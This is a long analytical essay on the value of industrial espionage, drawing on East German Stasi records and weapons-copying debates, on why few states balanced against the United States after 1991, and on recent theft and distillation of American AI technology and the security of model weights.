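East Germany provides much better evidence of what theft is worth, because its records survived. The foreign intelligence branch of the Stasi, the state security ministry, used a database called SIRA to log the scientific and technical material it received from informants in the West. Each entry gives the date, the source and keywords. The economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson matched the most common keywords to sixteen industrial sectors, which let them assign 151,627 items to at least one sector. Two-thirds of these items concerned computers and electronics.

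State companies could request technology they wanted to copy. In November 1986 the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, an optics and electronics company, asked for documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip, and several informants delivered them in 1988. East Germany showed off a prototype that September but never mass-produced the chip.

To measure the effect of spying, Glitz and Meyersson used total factor productivity, which is how much a sector produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They asked whether a sector that received more information over three years closed more of the gap with its West German counterpart over the next three. In simplified form, with W and E standing for West and East German productivity in a sector, they estimated:

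change in ln(W/E) = ρ × (items received ÷ output) + η × (gap in patents) − θ × ln(W/E) + sector effect + year effect

The patent term controls for each country's own research, and the next term controls for how far behind the sector already was. The sector and year effects remove steady differences between sectors and shocks that hit all of them at once. ρ is the effect of spying after these adjustments. A negative ρ means that spying narrowed the gap, and the estimate was −0.049. An extra 1.4 items per million euros of output (one standard deviation) therefore reduced the log productivity ratio by about 0.07.

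The Stasi may have chosen its targets based on how well a sector was doing, which would distort the result. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated the analysis using only informants already active at the start of the period, and again using the sudden loss of informants. Both methods produced somewhat larger effects. They also checked whether East German spying appeared to change the gap between West Germany and other developed countries, which it should not have, and found no significant effect. An informant might still have stopped reporting because an industry was in trouble, so some doubt remains.

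In the version published in the American Economic Review, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) concluded that without the spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) expresses the same result as productivity about 15 per cent higher with the spying. The 2017 working paper estimated that the ratio would have been only about 6 per cent lower, less than half the published effect, so the size of the estimate depends a good deal on modelling choices. The working paper's figures, converted here into ratios, show how far behind East Germany remained.

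| West German productivity as a multiple of East German | 1972 | 1989 | 1989 without spying |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sixteen sectors | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Computers and electronics | 4.8 | 5.2 | 6.6 |

Spying stopped East German electronics from falling much further behind, but the gap still widened. The last column probably exaggerates the benefit in electronics because it is based on the assumption that information was equally useful in every sector. Glitz and Meyersson found that it was far more useful in sectors close to the West German level. An item of information narrowed the gap about six times as much in the quarter of cases with the smallest gaps as in the quarter with the second-largest gaps. They found no clear effect in the quarter with the largest gaps. Electronics, the target of most East German spying, was therefore poorly placed to use the information.

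Most of the benefit also came from a small number of items. The Stasi rated only 2.8 per cent of the items it graded "very valuable", and these had by far the largest effect. But items graded as low in value seemed to help too, while average ones did not.

East Germany's spying returned about 10 billion euros a year, according to the American Economic Association. A former head of East German foreign intelligence put the service's whole operating budget in the late 1980s at 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks. Even if the estimated returns are several times too high, spying brought in far more than it cost.

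However, East German sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. By the working paper's estimate, a one-standard-deviation increase in stolen information reduced patenting by an amount equal to about half the East German average. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 that a company's own research also teaches it to understand other people's. A country that replaces research with theft may therefore gradually lose the absorptive capacity it needs to use what it steals. The historian Kristie Macrakis considers the East German programme a failure because the secrecy that protected spies conflicted with the openness that science needs. Glitz and Meyersson consider it a success because productivity rose even after they allowed for the lost research. These judgements are compatible if the gains came early and the damage accumulated slowly,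 but East Germany did not last long enough to test this.

The Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* gives reasons to be careful about applying the result elsewhere, including East Germany's planned economy and the Western embargo. Because East Germany had so little legal trade in technology, stolen designs may have been worth more to it than to a country that can also buy, license and invest.

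### Have weapons become too complex to copy?

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that copying the best weapons used to be fairly easy for an industrial country and no longer is. Its main examples are imperial Germany, which quickly matched Britain's Dreadnought battleship, and China, which has struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter despite foreign investment, trade and extensive cyber espionage. In 1905 Japan relied mostly on British-built warships, but by 1913 it had commissioned two warships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts.

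They attribute the change to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 has 5.6 million. Each new part can interact badly with many others, so the number of possible faults rises much faster than the number of parts. A country now needs an advanced arms industry before it can copy such weapons. Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit, meaning it is learned by experience and never written down. In 1900 a good engineer could take the important ideas abroad, but the knowledge behind a modern fighter is divided among thousands of people, so hiring or kidnapping one of them achieves little.

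In the interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019), Mauro Gilli said that stolen designs may be out of date or lack the production methods for certain materials. As an example, he said that China had been working on jet engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade, but its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests.

Critics doubt that complexity explains so much. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) points to export controls and intellectual property law, which block China's access to parts of the industrial base it would need. It also points to the legitimate arms trade, through which countries share technology willingly. If the controls explain China's lag, its rivals could lose their advantage by relaxing them. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019),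 Robert Farley, a specialist in military technology, objected that China may be behind the United States in stealth but is ahead of everyone else. That lead may matter more to China's neighbours than the gap with the American F-22.

A follower may also not need to copy the leader's technology. Gady suggested that China's anti-ship missiles, at around $1 million each, might be a better investment than aircraft carriers costing $13 billion. Gilli replied that China is also building carriers, fighters and submarines, so it evidently doesn't think missiles are enough.

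Since 2019, China has fitted Chinese engines to its J-20 stealth fighter, and new tailless combat aircraft appeared over the country in December 2024. Outsiders cannot tell how well these aircraft would perform against American ones. The Gillis had allowed that some countries might catch up with enough time and effort, so this progress counts more against the claim that catching up is impossible than against their argument.

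### On which side AI falls

Copying worked best for followers who were already close to the leader in technical ability, had people experienced in the technology and kept doing their own research. American cotton mills met all three conditions by 1815. Soviet computing had talented designers, but its factories were far behind and it gave up much of its original work.

Chinese AI laboratories are more like the cotton mills. Their models are about half a year behind the best American ones, and their researchers are skilled enough to understand and adapt a stolen training method. East Germany's experience suggests that theft helps followers like these most, and that a few important secrets, such as a much more efficient training method, would be worth more than a mass of ordinary documents.

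An AI follower could also copy a model before it goes out of date. Soviet engineers needed about seven years to reproduce a computer that IBM began to replace after five or six. Stolen model weights would work within days, and a leading model stays near the frontier for months. The copy is also exact, whereas drawings of a jet engine omit much of what a manufacturer must know to build one. The Gillis' argument therefore applies only weakly to the theft of a finished model.

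The argument about tacit knowledge has more force when the follower wants to build the next model. Much of the tacit knowledge this takes belongs to engineers who have managed very large training runs. They could take it abroad, as Samuel Slater took his knowledge of British cotton-spinning machinery to the United States. A democracy would find it even harder than Georgian Britain did to forbid them to emigrate.

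Advanced chips, like jet engines, are hard to copy. Making these chips requires extreme precision, specialised suppliers and years of practice, and China has struggled to do it despite hiring experienced people. SMIC, its largest chip manufacturer, advanced quickly after Liang Mong-song, a former research director at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, joined it in 2017, but it still cannot buy ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines. China could copy AI models much sooner than it could make enough chips to run them on as large a scale as the United States.

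The Soviet experience with IBM is most relevant to laboratories that rely on distillation, because they have to wait for the leader's next model just as the builders of the Unified System waited for IBM's next computer. They would become more dependent if distillation replaced their own research, as stolen information seems to have replaced research in East Germany. Chinese laboratories still publish original methods, so distillation has not replaced their research on any large scale. A drop in original work would be an early sign that this was changing.

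For most other states, the main limit is absorptive capacity. A government without an experienced AI laboratory could do little to improve stolen weights, so the theft would give it only a model a few months ahead of the best open-weight ones.

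## Why few states allied against the United States after 1991

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, the United States became the only superpower. By the mid-2000s it accounted for nearly half of the world's military spending. Most other large states did not ally against it, although many political scientists had expected them to, as European states had against Napoleon. Germany and Japan kept their alliances with the United States, and NATO grew from 16 members to 32, with 14 of the new members coming from formerly communist Europe. Only Russia and China drew together in opposition, slowly and without promising to defend each other.

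### What the theory predicted

Waltz wrote in 1988 that "in international politics, success leads to failure" (quoted in Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit*). In "The Unipolar Illusion" (1993), the political scientist Christopher Layne applied Waltz's balance-of-power theory to a unipolar world, in which one great power is far stronger than the rest. He argued that no state can rely on the strongest one to restrain itself, and that because economies grow at different rates, some second-rank states will eventually be able to compete. Competition then pushes them to copy the leader's methods. Layne pointed to France in 1660 and Britain in 1860, which both dominated until new great powers rose to challenge them. He expected new great powers to challenge the United States in the same way between 2000 and 2010.

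Layne (1997), in *From Preponderance to Offshore Balancing*, still gave American preponderance "perhaps another decade". Waltz thought that Germany and Japan would become great powers again, probably with nuclear weapons. By 2000 neither had done so, and he called the state of world politics "unnatural". He maintained that a balance would return but said that his theory could not be used to predict when, which makes his claim very hard to disprove.

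In 2006 Layne conceded that no new great power had emerged to restore the balance, at least "not yet". But he argued in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* that his critics had confused trying to balance with succeeding. States may try for years before the distribution of power changes, so the lack of a new balance did not prove that nobody was trying.

### A lead too large to match

William Wohlforth, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, thought other states had good reason not to ally against the United States. In "The Stability of a Unipolar World" (1999), he argued that the American lead was unusual because it covered military, economic and technological power at once. Matching it would take a coalition of nearly all the other major states. Any of them that armed heavily would alarm its neighbours long before it worried Washington, and they would turn to the United States for help.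 He concluded that American primacy might last as long as the Cold War had.

The larger the leader's share of the world's military strength, the harder it is for a coalition to equal it. If the leader has 30 per cent, a coalition needs 43 per cent of the rest; if the leader has 45 per cent, it needs 82 per cent. No coalition can equal a leader with more than half. In the 2000s the United States accounted for close to half of the world's military spending, and its allies accounted for a large part of the remainder. Spending somewhat overstates the difficulty of opposing the leader, because a state that only wants to defend itself doesn't need to equal the leader everywhere.

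Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks went further in *World Out of Balance* (2008), arguing that the United States could push for changes to the international system, even unilaterally, "without sparking counterbalancing" (quoted in the introduction to a journal issue about the book, also called *World Out of Balance*, 2011).

On this view, opposition should grow if the American lead shrinks, so it matters how far China has caught up. Brooks and Wohlforth argued in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the 21st Century* (2016) that China would take much longer to turn its wealth into military power than earlier rising states had, because modern weapons are much harder to build. In 2023 they still placed the United States "safely above China". Shifrinson replied in *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023) that the American era was over. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, an article in a Central European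 journal, counts Russia as a third great power. Scholars with the same data disagree about how many great powers there are, so governments may also misjudge whether they could match the leader.

### Distance, intentions and free riders

Walt's explanation depends more on geography and intentions, and less on the size of the lead. The United States is an ocean away from every other major power, while those powers are close to one another. Poland worries more about Russia than about the United States, and Japan worries more about China. The United States also showed no wish to annex their territory.

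The invasion of Iraq in 2003 came close to testing Walt's theory, because American behaviour changed sharply while American power changed little. Opposition increased, as Walt expected. A theory based on power alone would not explain that increase. But the opposition stayed diplomatic and did not last. France, which had led it, rejoined NATO's military command in 2009, having left in 1966.

A state that does feel threatened may still leave others to restrain the dominant country, because restraint is a collective good that benefits every state whether or not it helped. Suppose restraint would be worth 10 to each of ten states, and that each state that contributes gives up 3 and raises the chance of success by ten percentage points. A contribution is then worth 10 to the group but only 1 to the state that makes it, which is less than the 3 it gives up, so each state waits for the others. Kenneth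 Waltz's followers answer that geography partly solves this problem. They expect a dominant state's neighbours to balance first, because neighbours have the most to lose and can fight from defensive positions at home. They expect very weak states to join the stronger side and those in between to hedge (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, *The Balance of Power in World History*, 2007). The United States has only two land neighbours, Canada and Mexico, and neither could hope to balance it.

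### Soft balancing and its critics

Robert Pape and T. V. Paul, writing separately in 2005, argued that states were resisting the United States by means short of military alliance. Pape wrote that states could practise this soft balancing by denying the superpower the use of their territory, using diplomatic procedure to delay it, strengthening their economies at its expense, or signalling that they were ready to join a coalition against it. His main evidence came from the Iraq War. France, Germany and Russia worked against United Nations authorisation for the invasion, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American ground troops attack from Turkish territory, so the United States had to give up its planned northern front.

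French officials sometimes described their aims in these terms. Hubert Védrine, the foreign minister, said in 1999 that all of France's foreign policy aimed at a world "composed of several poles, not just one".

Layne added two other forms, economic prebalancing and "leash-slipping". Layne places economic prebalancing between soft and military balancing. A state first closes the economic and technological gap with the leader and puts off an arms build-up that would be premature. In leash-slipping, a state that does not expect the leader to attack it builds up military power so that it can act independently of the leader. The British and French nuclear bombs of the 1950s and 1960s fit this description well.

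Critics replied that this was ordinary bargaining under a new name. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander called it "identical to traditional diplomatic friction" and pointed out that European governments had not raised their military spending. Brooks and Wohlforth found other motives for each of the standard examples. Russia, for instance, sold arms to China and reactor technology to Iran because its factories needed customers.

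The disagreement is about why a state resists. A state is balancing if it objects to American power, and bargaining if it objects to a particular policy and would object to the same policy from a weaker country. The critics have the better case on Iraq, because many people, including many Americans, thought the war was a mistake for reasons unrelated to the balance of power. Prebalancing is even harder to test, since every government wants economic growth. China's growth did later pay for a large military build-up, but China would have wanted to grow anyway. Soft measures can still hinder the leader, as the Turkish vote did, but they did not stop the invasion.

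### Five centuries of alliances

The years since 1991 are a single case, so scholars have looked for patterns in earlier ones. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, studied alliances among the great powers over the past five centuries. They separated the European system, where the leader was the state with the strongest army, from the global maritime system, where it was the state with the strongest navy. They then asked whether other great powers allied against the leader more often, and in larger numbers, as its share of power grew.

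In Europe, coalitions against the leading land power were common. Contrary to what Waltz would expect, the leading naval power faced fewer and smaller coalitions the more it dominated, and great powers allied with it more often than against it. Levy and Thompson are therefore not puzzled that no coalition formed against the United States, the leading sea power of its time.

They attribute the difference to what armies and navies can do. A large army can cross a border, occupy land and replace a government. Sea powers keep smaller armies and mostly want access to markets, and their navies may protect trade that also benefits other states. The blog post *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010) reproduces their quotation from Norman Angell, a British writer who asked in 1915 why the world feared German militarism but not British "marinism". Angell answered that only militarism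 encroached on political freedom.

Many people in India would have disagreed with Angell, but that is consistent with the theory, which is only that sea powers seldom threaten the territory of other great powers. Weaker peoples had much more to fear from them. Even great powers sometimes combined against the leading navy, as France, Spain and the Netherlands did against Britain during the American War of Independence. The result also depends on few countries, because only a handful have been leading sea powers. The United States is also more than a sea power. It has kept large forces in Europe and Asia since 1945, and it overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq.

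### When coalitions failed

In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) compared eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years to see whether balance-of-power theory worked outside modern Europe, where scholars had developed it. The cases in the companion book by Kaufman and colleagues include Assyria, the Greek cities and Persia, Rome, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

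For each system, the researchers asked who ended up dominant and whether other states had tried to prevent that dominance by forming alliances, building up their own strength or copying the leader's methods. They counted an action as balancing only if it aimed to stop a state from dominating the whole system. By this definition, a state that joined the strongest power against a local rival was bandwagoning. So Poland's decision to join NATO would count as bandwagoning, while Walt would call it balancing against Russia.

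In many periods, one state came to dominate the others, sometimes after they had tried to stop it and lost. *Collections* (2023), a history blog, counts two and arguably three wars in which Rome defeated a large coalition formed to contain it. In China, several kingdoms formed alliances against the western state of Qin, but Qin bribed ministers, bought off one rival while attacking another, and had conquered them all by 221 BCE. States were also unsure which state was the real danger, and weakening the current leader could clear the way for a worse one.

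Wohlforth and colleagues concluded that their evidence contradicts any theory that state systems tend towards balance. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, an academic's blog post about his review of four books on the subject, reaches a similar conclusion about the theory's stronger versions. Modern Europe may have stayed balanced partly because powerful newcomers, above all Russia and the United States, kept entering from its edges.

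The older cases are good evidence that coalitions often fail, but weaker evidence about what would happen today. Conquest was profitable when wealth came from farmland. Nationalism has since made conquered people harder to rule, and nuclear weapons have made it extremely dangerous to invade states that have them. The older cases do show that the lack of a coalition against the United States after 1991 does not prove it was harmless. Qin's rivals also failed to hold together, and Qin then conquered them.

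### What coalitions have needed

States seem to ally against a dominant state only when it threatens their territory or independence, they can still reverse its lead, they have at least one strong partner and they trust each other enough to act together. The table gives rough judgements of whether these conditions held in four cases.

| Dominant state | Threat to others' territory | Could they reverse the lead? | Strong partner | Trust | Result |
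|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1813 | High | Yes, after Napoleon's defeat in Russia | Britain, Russia | Enough, with British money | Coalition won |
| Soviet Union in Europe, 1949 | High | Yes | United States | Fairly high | NATO |
| Qin, third century BCE | High | Only early on | Several kingdoms | Low | Alliances broke up |
| United States, 1992 to 2010 | High only for some weak states | No | None | Low | No coalition |

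All four conditions in the table were missing in the American case, so it cannot show which one mattered most. The case of Qin is more informative because it shows that a threat alone is not enough to hold an alliance together. Qin's rivals faced conquest and had strong partners, but they could not stay united.

### Russia and China

Cooperation between Russia and China is the main evidence for Waltz's side. In 1997 they issued a joint declaration in favour of a multipolar world, and in 2001 they signed a friendship treaty. Russia sold China fighter aircraft, submarines and air-defence missiles, and their armed forces have exercised together since 2005. In February 2022 their leaders announced a friendship with "no limits". After Russia invaded Ukraine that month, China bought Russian oil and supplied machine tools and electronics that Russian arms factories needed. In Toje's *Will China's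 Rise Be Peaceful?*, the historian Michael Cox calls the pair an "axis of opposition".

But neither Russia nor China has promised to fight for the other. Their 2001 treaty requires them only to consult if one feels threatened, and China has never recognised Russia's annexation of Crimea. Brooks and Wohlforth noted that Russian arms makers badly needed customers in the 1990s, so the early sales to China are weak evidence of balancing. The later cooperation is harder to explain that way, especially Chinese support for Russia under heavy Western sanctions.

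The timing of Russian-Chinese cooperation fits Wohlforth's argument better than Waltz's. Waltz's theory implies that greater power provokes greater resistance, but the cooperation was fairly shallow in the 1990s and early 2000s, when the American lead was largest. It deepened as China's economy grew to well over half the size of America's. As Wohlforth's argument implies, other states resisted more once they had some prospect of success. In Waltz's defense, states need time to build up their strength. Russia's own quarrel with the West was also growing, so the size of the lead is only part of the explanation.

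Walt's theory helps to explain why Russia and China balanced against the United States and others didn't. American allies and forces are close to both countries, in Japan, South Korea, Poland and the Baltic states. An ocean therefore reassured them less, and the United States looked much more like a land power to them than it did to Brazil or India. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia without United Nations authorisation, and American aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Both governments also suspected Washington of wanting to replace them.

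The alignment between Russia and China has also driven other states closer to Washington. Finland and Sweden joined NATO after Russia invaded Ukraine, and Japan and India increased military cooperation with the United States largely because of China. A coalition against the leader may stay small because its strongest members frighten their neighbours more than the leader does.

### Whether a decisive AI lead would provoke a coalition

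Like sea power, the American lead in AI has so far threatened other states' income and independence more than their territory. American companies also sell access to their models, which gives foreign customers a reason to stay on good terms with the United States. By Levy and Thompson's reasoning, most states should resent depending on the United States but not ally against it. A decisive advantage would give them more reason to ally, because a country that could disable other states' nuclear forces could dictate to them without sending an army. But while satellites can detect an army massing on a border, a model that can break into a military command network might stay secret until someone uses it. Other governments could easily notice the danger too late, or imagine one that doesn't exist.

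Other states could not match the United States in AI compute by pooling their chips, because it has well over half of the world's total. The American lead in model quality is smaller, with China alone only about half a year behind. Other states could also try to hold the United States back. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips and the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, so a coalition with both could deprive American laboratories of new hardware. But both rely on the United States for their defence, and would be very unlikely to join unless they came to fear it more than China or Russia.

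States that wanted to oppose the United States in 1992 had no strong partner. Today they would have China, which makes opposing an AI leader more feasible than opposing the United States was then. Russia's alignment with China already provides the beginnings of a coalition. But if Japan, India or Vietnam helped China overtake the United States, they could end up with a leader much closer to their own borders. Coalition members would also have to trust one another with model weights, which cannot be recovered once shared. Much as Qin exploited doubts among its rivals, the leader could exploit these doubts by offering chips or models to the first state to leave the coalition.

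Since balancing is most likely to work before a lead becomes decisive, a state has to choose between acting early and waiting to see how the lead develops. Let *q* be the chance that the lead becomes decisive, *h* the harm that domination would do to a state, and *c* the cost of balancing. Early action succeeds with probability *s*, and action delayed until the danger is plain succeeds with the lower probability *s′*. If a state that waits balances only when the danger proves real, early action is better when

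*q*(*s* − *s′*)*h* > (1 − *q*)*c*

The left side is the harm that a state can expect to avoid by acting early. The right side is what it can expect to waste if the lead proves harmless. Suppose a government puts the chance of a decisive lead at 10 per cent, and delay would cut the chance of success from 60 to 10 per cent. It should then act early if domination would be more than 18 times as bad as balancing. A government that fears losing its independence would easily judge domination to be that much worse.

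The calculation leaves out some good reasons to wait. Early balancing may alarm the leader into moving faster, and a state may waste its effort if it opposes the wrong country. *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, a study of how states respond to rising powers, treats the value of delay as one of the main influences on whether they balance. The chance to free ride also makes balancing less worthwhile. If a state's own contribution changes the chance of success by only 5 percentage points instead of 50, domination would have to be 180 times as harmful to it as the burden of balancing before balancing was worthwhile.

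Past coalitions have also formed slowly. Western states signed the NATO treaty four years after the Second World War ended, and Russia and China took more than two decades to reach their present, limited cooperation. If AI research sped up enough to turn a small lead into a decisive one within a year or two, a new alliance would probably come too late. Governments would more likely turn to theft or sabotage, which they can begin without anyone else's agreement.

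## How American AI capabilities have been taken, 2023 to 2026

American AI companies lead by only about half a year, but thieves have already targeted their technology. A Google engineer copied more than two thousand pages of secrets about the company's data centres while planning a business in China. American security agencies accuse six Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American models. Security specialists worry most about a foreign government stealing the weights of a leading model, though few thefts of weights are publicly known.

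### The Google documents

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. A company needs this kind of knowledge to train and run large models in its own data centres. The charges did not concern any model's weights.

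About a month after the first upload, Ding was discussing the post of chief technology officer at Rongshu, a Chinese start-up. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* recounts that he told Google about neither. In November he circulated a document that cited experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used Ding's badge to make him appear to be at the office. In December, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

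On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires a thief to know or intend that a foreign government will benefit. This was the first American conviction for economic espionage involving AI. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding had meant to help the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Prosecutors had pointed to his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. But he applied in late 2023, after the period covered by the charges, May 2022 to April 2023. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison for the thefts.

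The American government is still pursuing the link to China. The Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal, and on 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three companies connected with it. China's commerce ministry replied that Chinese progress in AI comes from long-term research and has nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

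The government "proved a theft and did not prove a state", according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Ding therefore resembles Samuel Slater more than Klaus Fuchs. Slater took his knowledge of cotton mills to Rhode Island because he expected to do well there, while Fuchs worked for Soviet intelligence, and his reports went to a scientist who could ask for more information. A government can benefit from people like Slater without recruiting them if it makes sure that investors and grants are available to those who arrive with useful knowledge. Shanghai's talent programme may have attracted Ding in this way, whether or not anyone in the government knew what he had taken.

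China does not seem to have gained much from the theft. Ding's lawyers say that Zhisuan is defunct, and no public evidence shows that a Chinese laboratory trained a better model because of his files. Drawings of Google's chips are of limited use to a company that cannot get comparable chips made. The software for coordinating thousands of processors would be easier to adapt, because Chinese data centres must do the same with different hardware. Because Ding was caught, his case is a poor guide to how often employees take secrets or how much the more careful ones obtain.

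### Six companies and billions of tokens

American companies sell the outputs of their models, so a rival can train its own model on those outputs, a method called distillation, without breaking into anything. OpenAI complained about this after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. In early 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic said that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had distilled their models on a large scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The White House made the same accusation in an April memo, blaming "foreign entities, principally based in China", as quoted by PC Gamer.

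The most detailed public accusation came in September 2026, when the NSA (National Security Agency, America's electronic spying agency), the FBI and the cyber-defence agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* reports that the companies allegedly made millions of requests since at least late 2024, yielding billions of tokens (words or parts of words). They allegedly drew on the main American model families, Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

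According to the agencies, DeepSeek used outputs from American models to help train its V3 and R1 models, especially in reasoning, writing and specialised work such as law. Moonshot AI had started doing the same by mid-2025, concentrating on software engineering and mathematics for its Kimi models. Alibaba distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models. By mid-2026, Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to teach its own models to reason step by step. If these dates are right, at least one Chinese company was learning from some of the newest American models.

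The agencies judged that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that being aware of the campaigns is different from directing them, and that the agencies called even awareness only likely. Beijing could easily have known about the campaigns without ordering them, because the companies had commercial reasons to distil and a government that wanted them to catch up would not have needed to intervene. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI, and the six companies did not reply to requests for comment. In April the embassy had dismissed the White House's version of the allegations as "pure slander".

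American officials have promised to share intelligence with the companies, though Tom Uren doubts that this will frighten Chinese laboratories much (*U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, 2026). The September advisory also suggests that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. American intelligence did something similar in 1982, when it supplied Soviet buyers with faulty chips. But those buyers were known collectors, whereas an AI company acting on suspicion will sometimes give worse answers to an ordinary customer, who cannot find out. Foreign governments that buy American models may conclude that they cannot be sure the answers they get are unaltered.

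### How much distillation explains

The agencies call distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop models. According to ExecutiveGov, the agencies also claim that distillation has narrowed the gap with American models while cutting the cost of research and computing. They criticize the well-known figure of $5.6 million that DeepSeek reportedly spent on training, because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained by distillation.

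A small amount of good data can matter a great deal late in training, when a model that has already learned language and facts is learning to solve problems. DeepSeek made several smaller models much better at reasoning with about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. Distillation could therefore have contributed a lot to V3 even if American models supplied only ten billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek says it used. But the smaller models had to be fairly good beforehand, so a company still needs its own chips and engineers to produce a model that distillation can improve this much.

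80,000 Hours estimates that China's chip shortage alone puts it about 13 months behind and that distillation closes half the gap. Together, these estimates roughly imply a remaining lag of six and a half months, which is very close to what testers measure. That leaves no room for any gains from Chinese engineers using their chips more efficiently, though they have published methods for doing so. So either distillation closes less than half the gap or the chip shortage puts China more than 13 months behind.

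Other reasons for caution are that the evidence comes mostly from companies that compete with the accused and from a government that wants to restrain China, and that the companies can count suspicious requests but can't see what happened to the answers. A convincing measurement of how much the answers helped would compare two versions of the same Chinese model, one trained with the outputs of American models and one without. Only the Chinese laboratories could make that comparison.

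If Chinese laboratories rely mainly on distillation, their models should fall further behind as American companies restrict access. But Washington has also tightened the rules on renting chips, so a wider gap would have two possible causes. For now, it seems most likely that distillation saves Chinese laboratories some months and a good deal of money, and that they would still be serious competitors without it.

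### Weights, and how well the laboratories guard them

No one has shown that Ding or the distillers obtained the weights of a leading model. The best-known loss of weights was a leak in March 2023, when somebody posted Meta's LLaMA for anyone to download. Meta had offered LLaMA only to approved researchers, but it published the weights of the next version itself a few months later.

The lack of known thefts is only mildly reassuring. Copying weights leaves the original in place, and a government that stole them would have every reason to keep the theft secret. Historians were still identifying Soviet spies at Los Alamos seventy years later. A government that stole a model would not sell it either, so the lag of China's public models is weak evidence of what its intelligence services might be running.

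The usual scale for judging a laboratory's defences comes from the research organisation RAND. RAND (2024) counted 38 ways to attack model weights, from tricking an employee to seizing the building by military force. It sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and matched each class with a security level. A laboratory reaches a level when its protections should stop the matching class of attacker.

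| Level | Attackers the protections should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

Attackers vary widely in capability. In RAND's example, an amateur trying to find and exploit an existing flaw in the software a model runs on might have less than a 20 per cent chance of success, and the most capable state more than 80 per cent. In 2024 RAND listed several measures that laboratories could take within a year, including keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems and letting fewer people near them. None was in wide use. Stopping the most capable states would also require some measures that were not yet technically possible.

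On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below RAND's security level 3 (SL3), which means their defences should stop most criminals but not a determined effort by China. The ratings came from two unnamed people, and Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that Reuters could not verify the ratings. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, said on the record that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (quoted by Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*).

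Anthropic had said much the same about itself in a risk report that August, acknowledging that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods. It believed no leading developer had reached the necessary level. A company has little to gain from exaggerating its own weakness, so this admission is better evidence than the anonymous ratings. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the task required companies and governments to keep working together.

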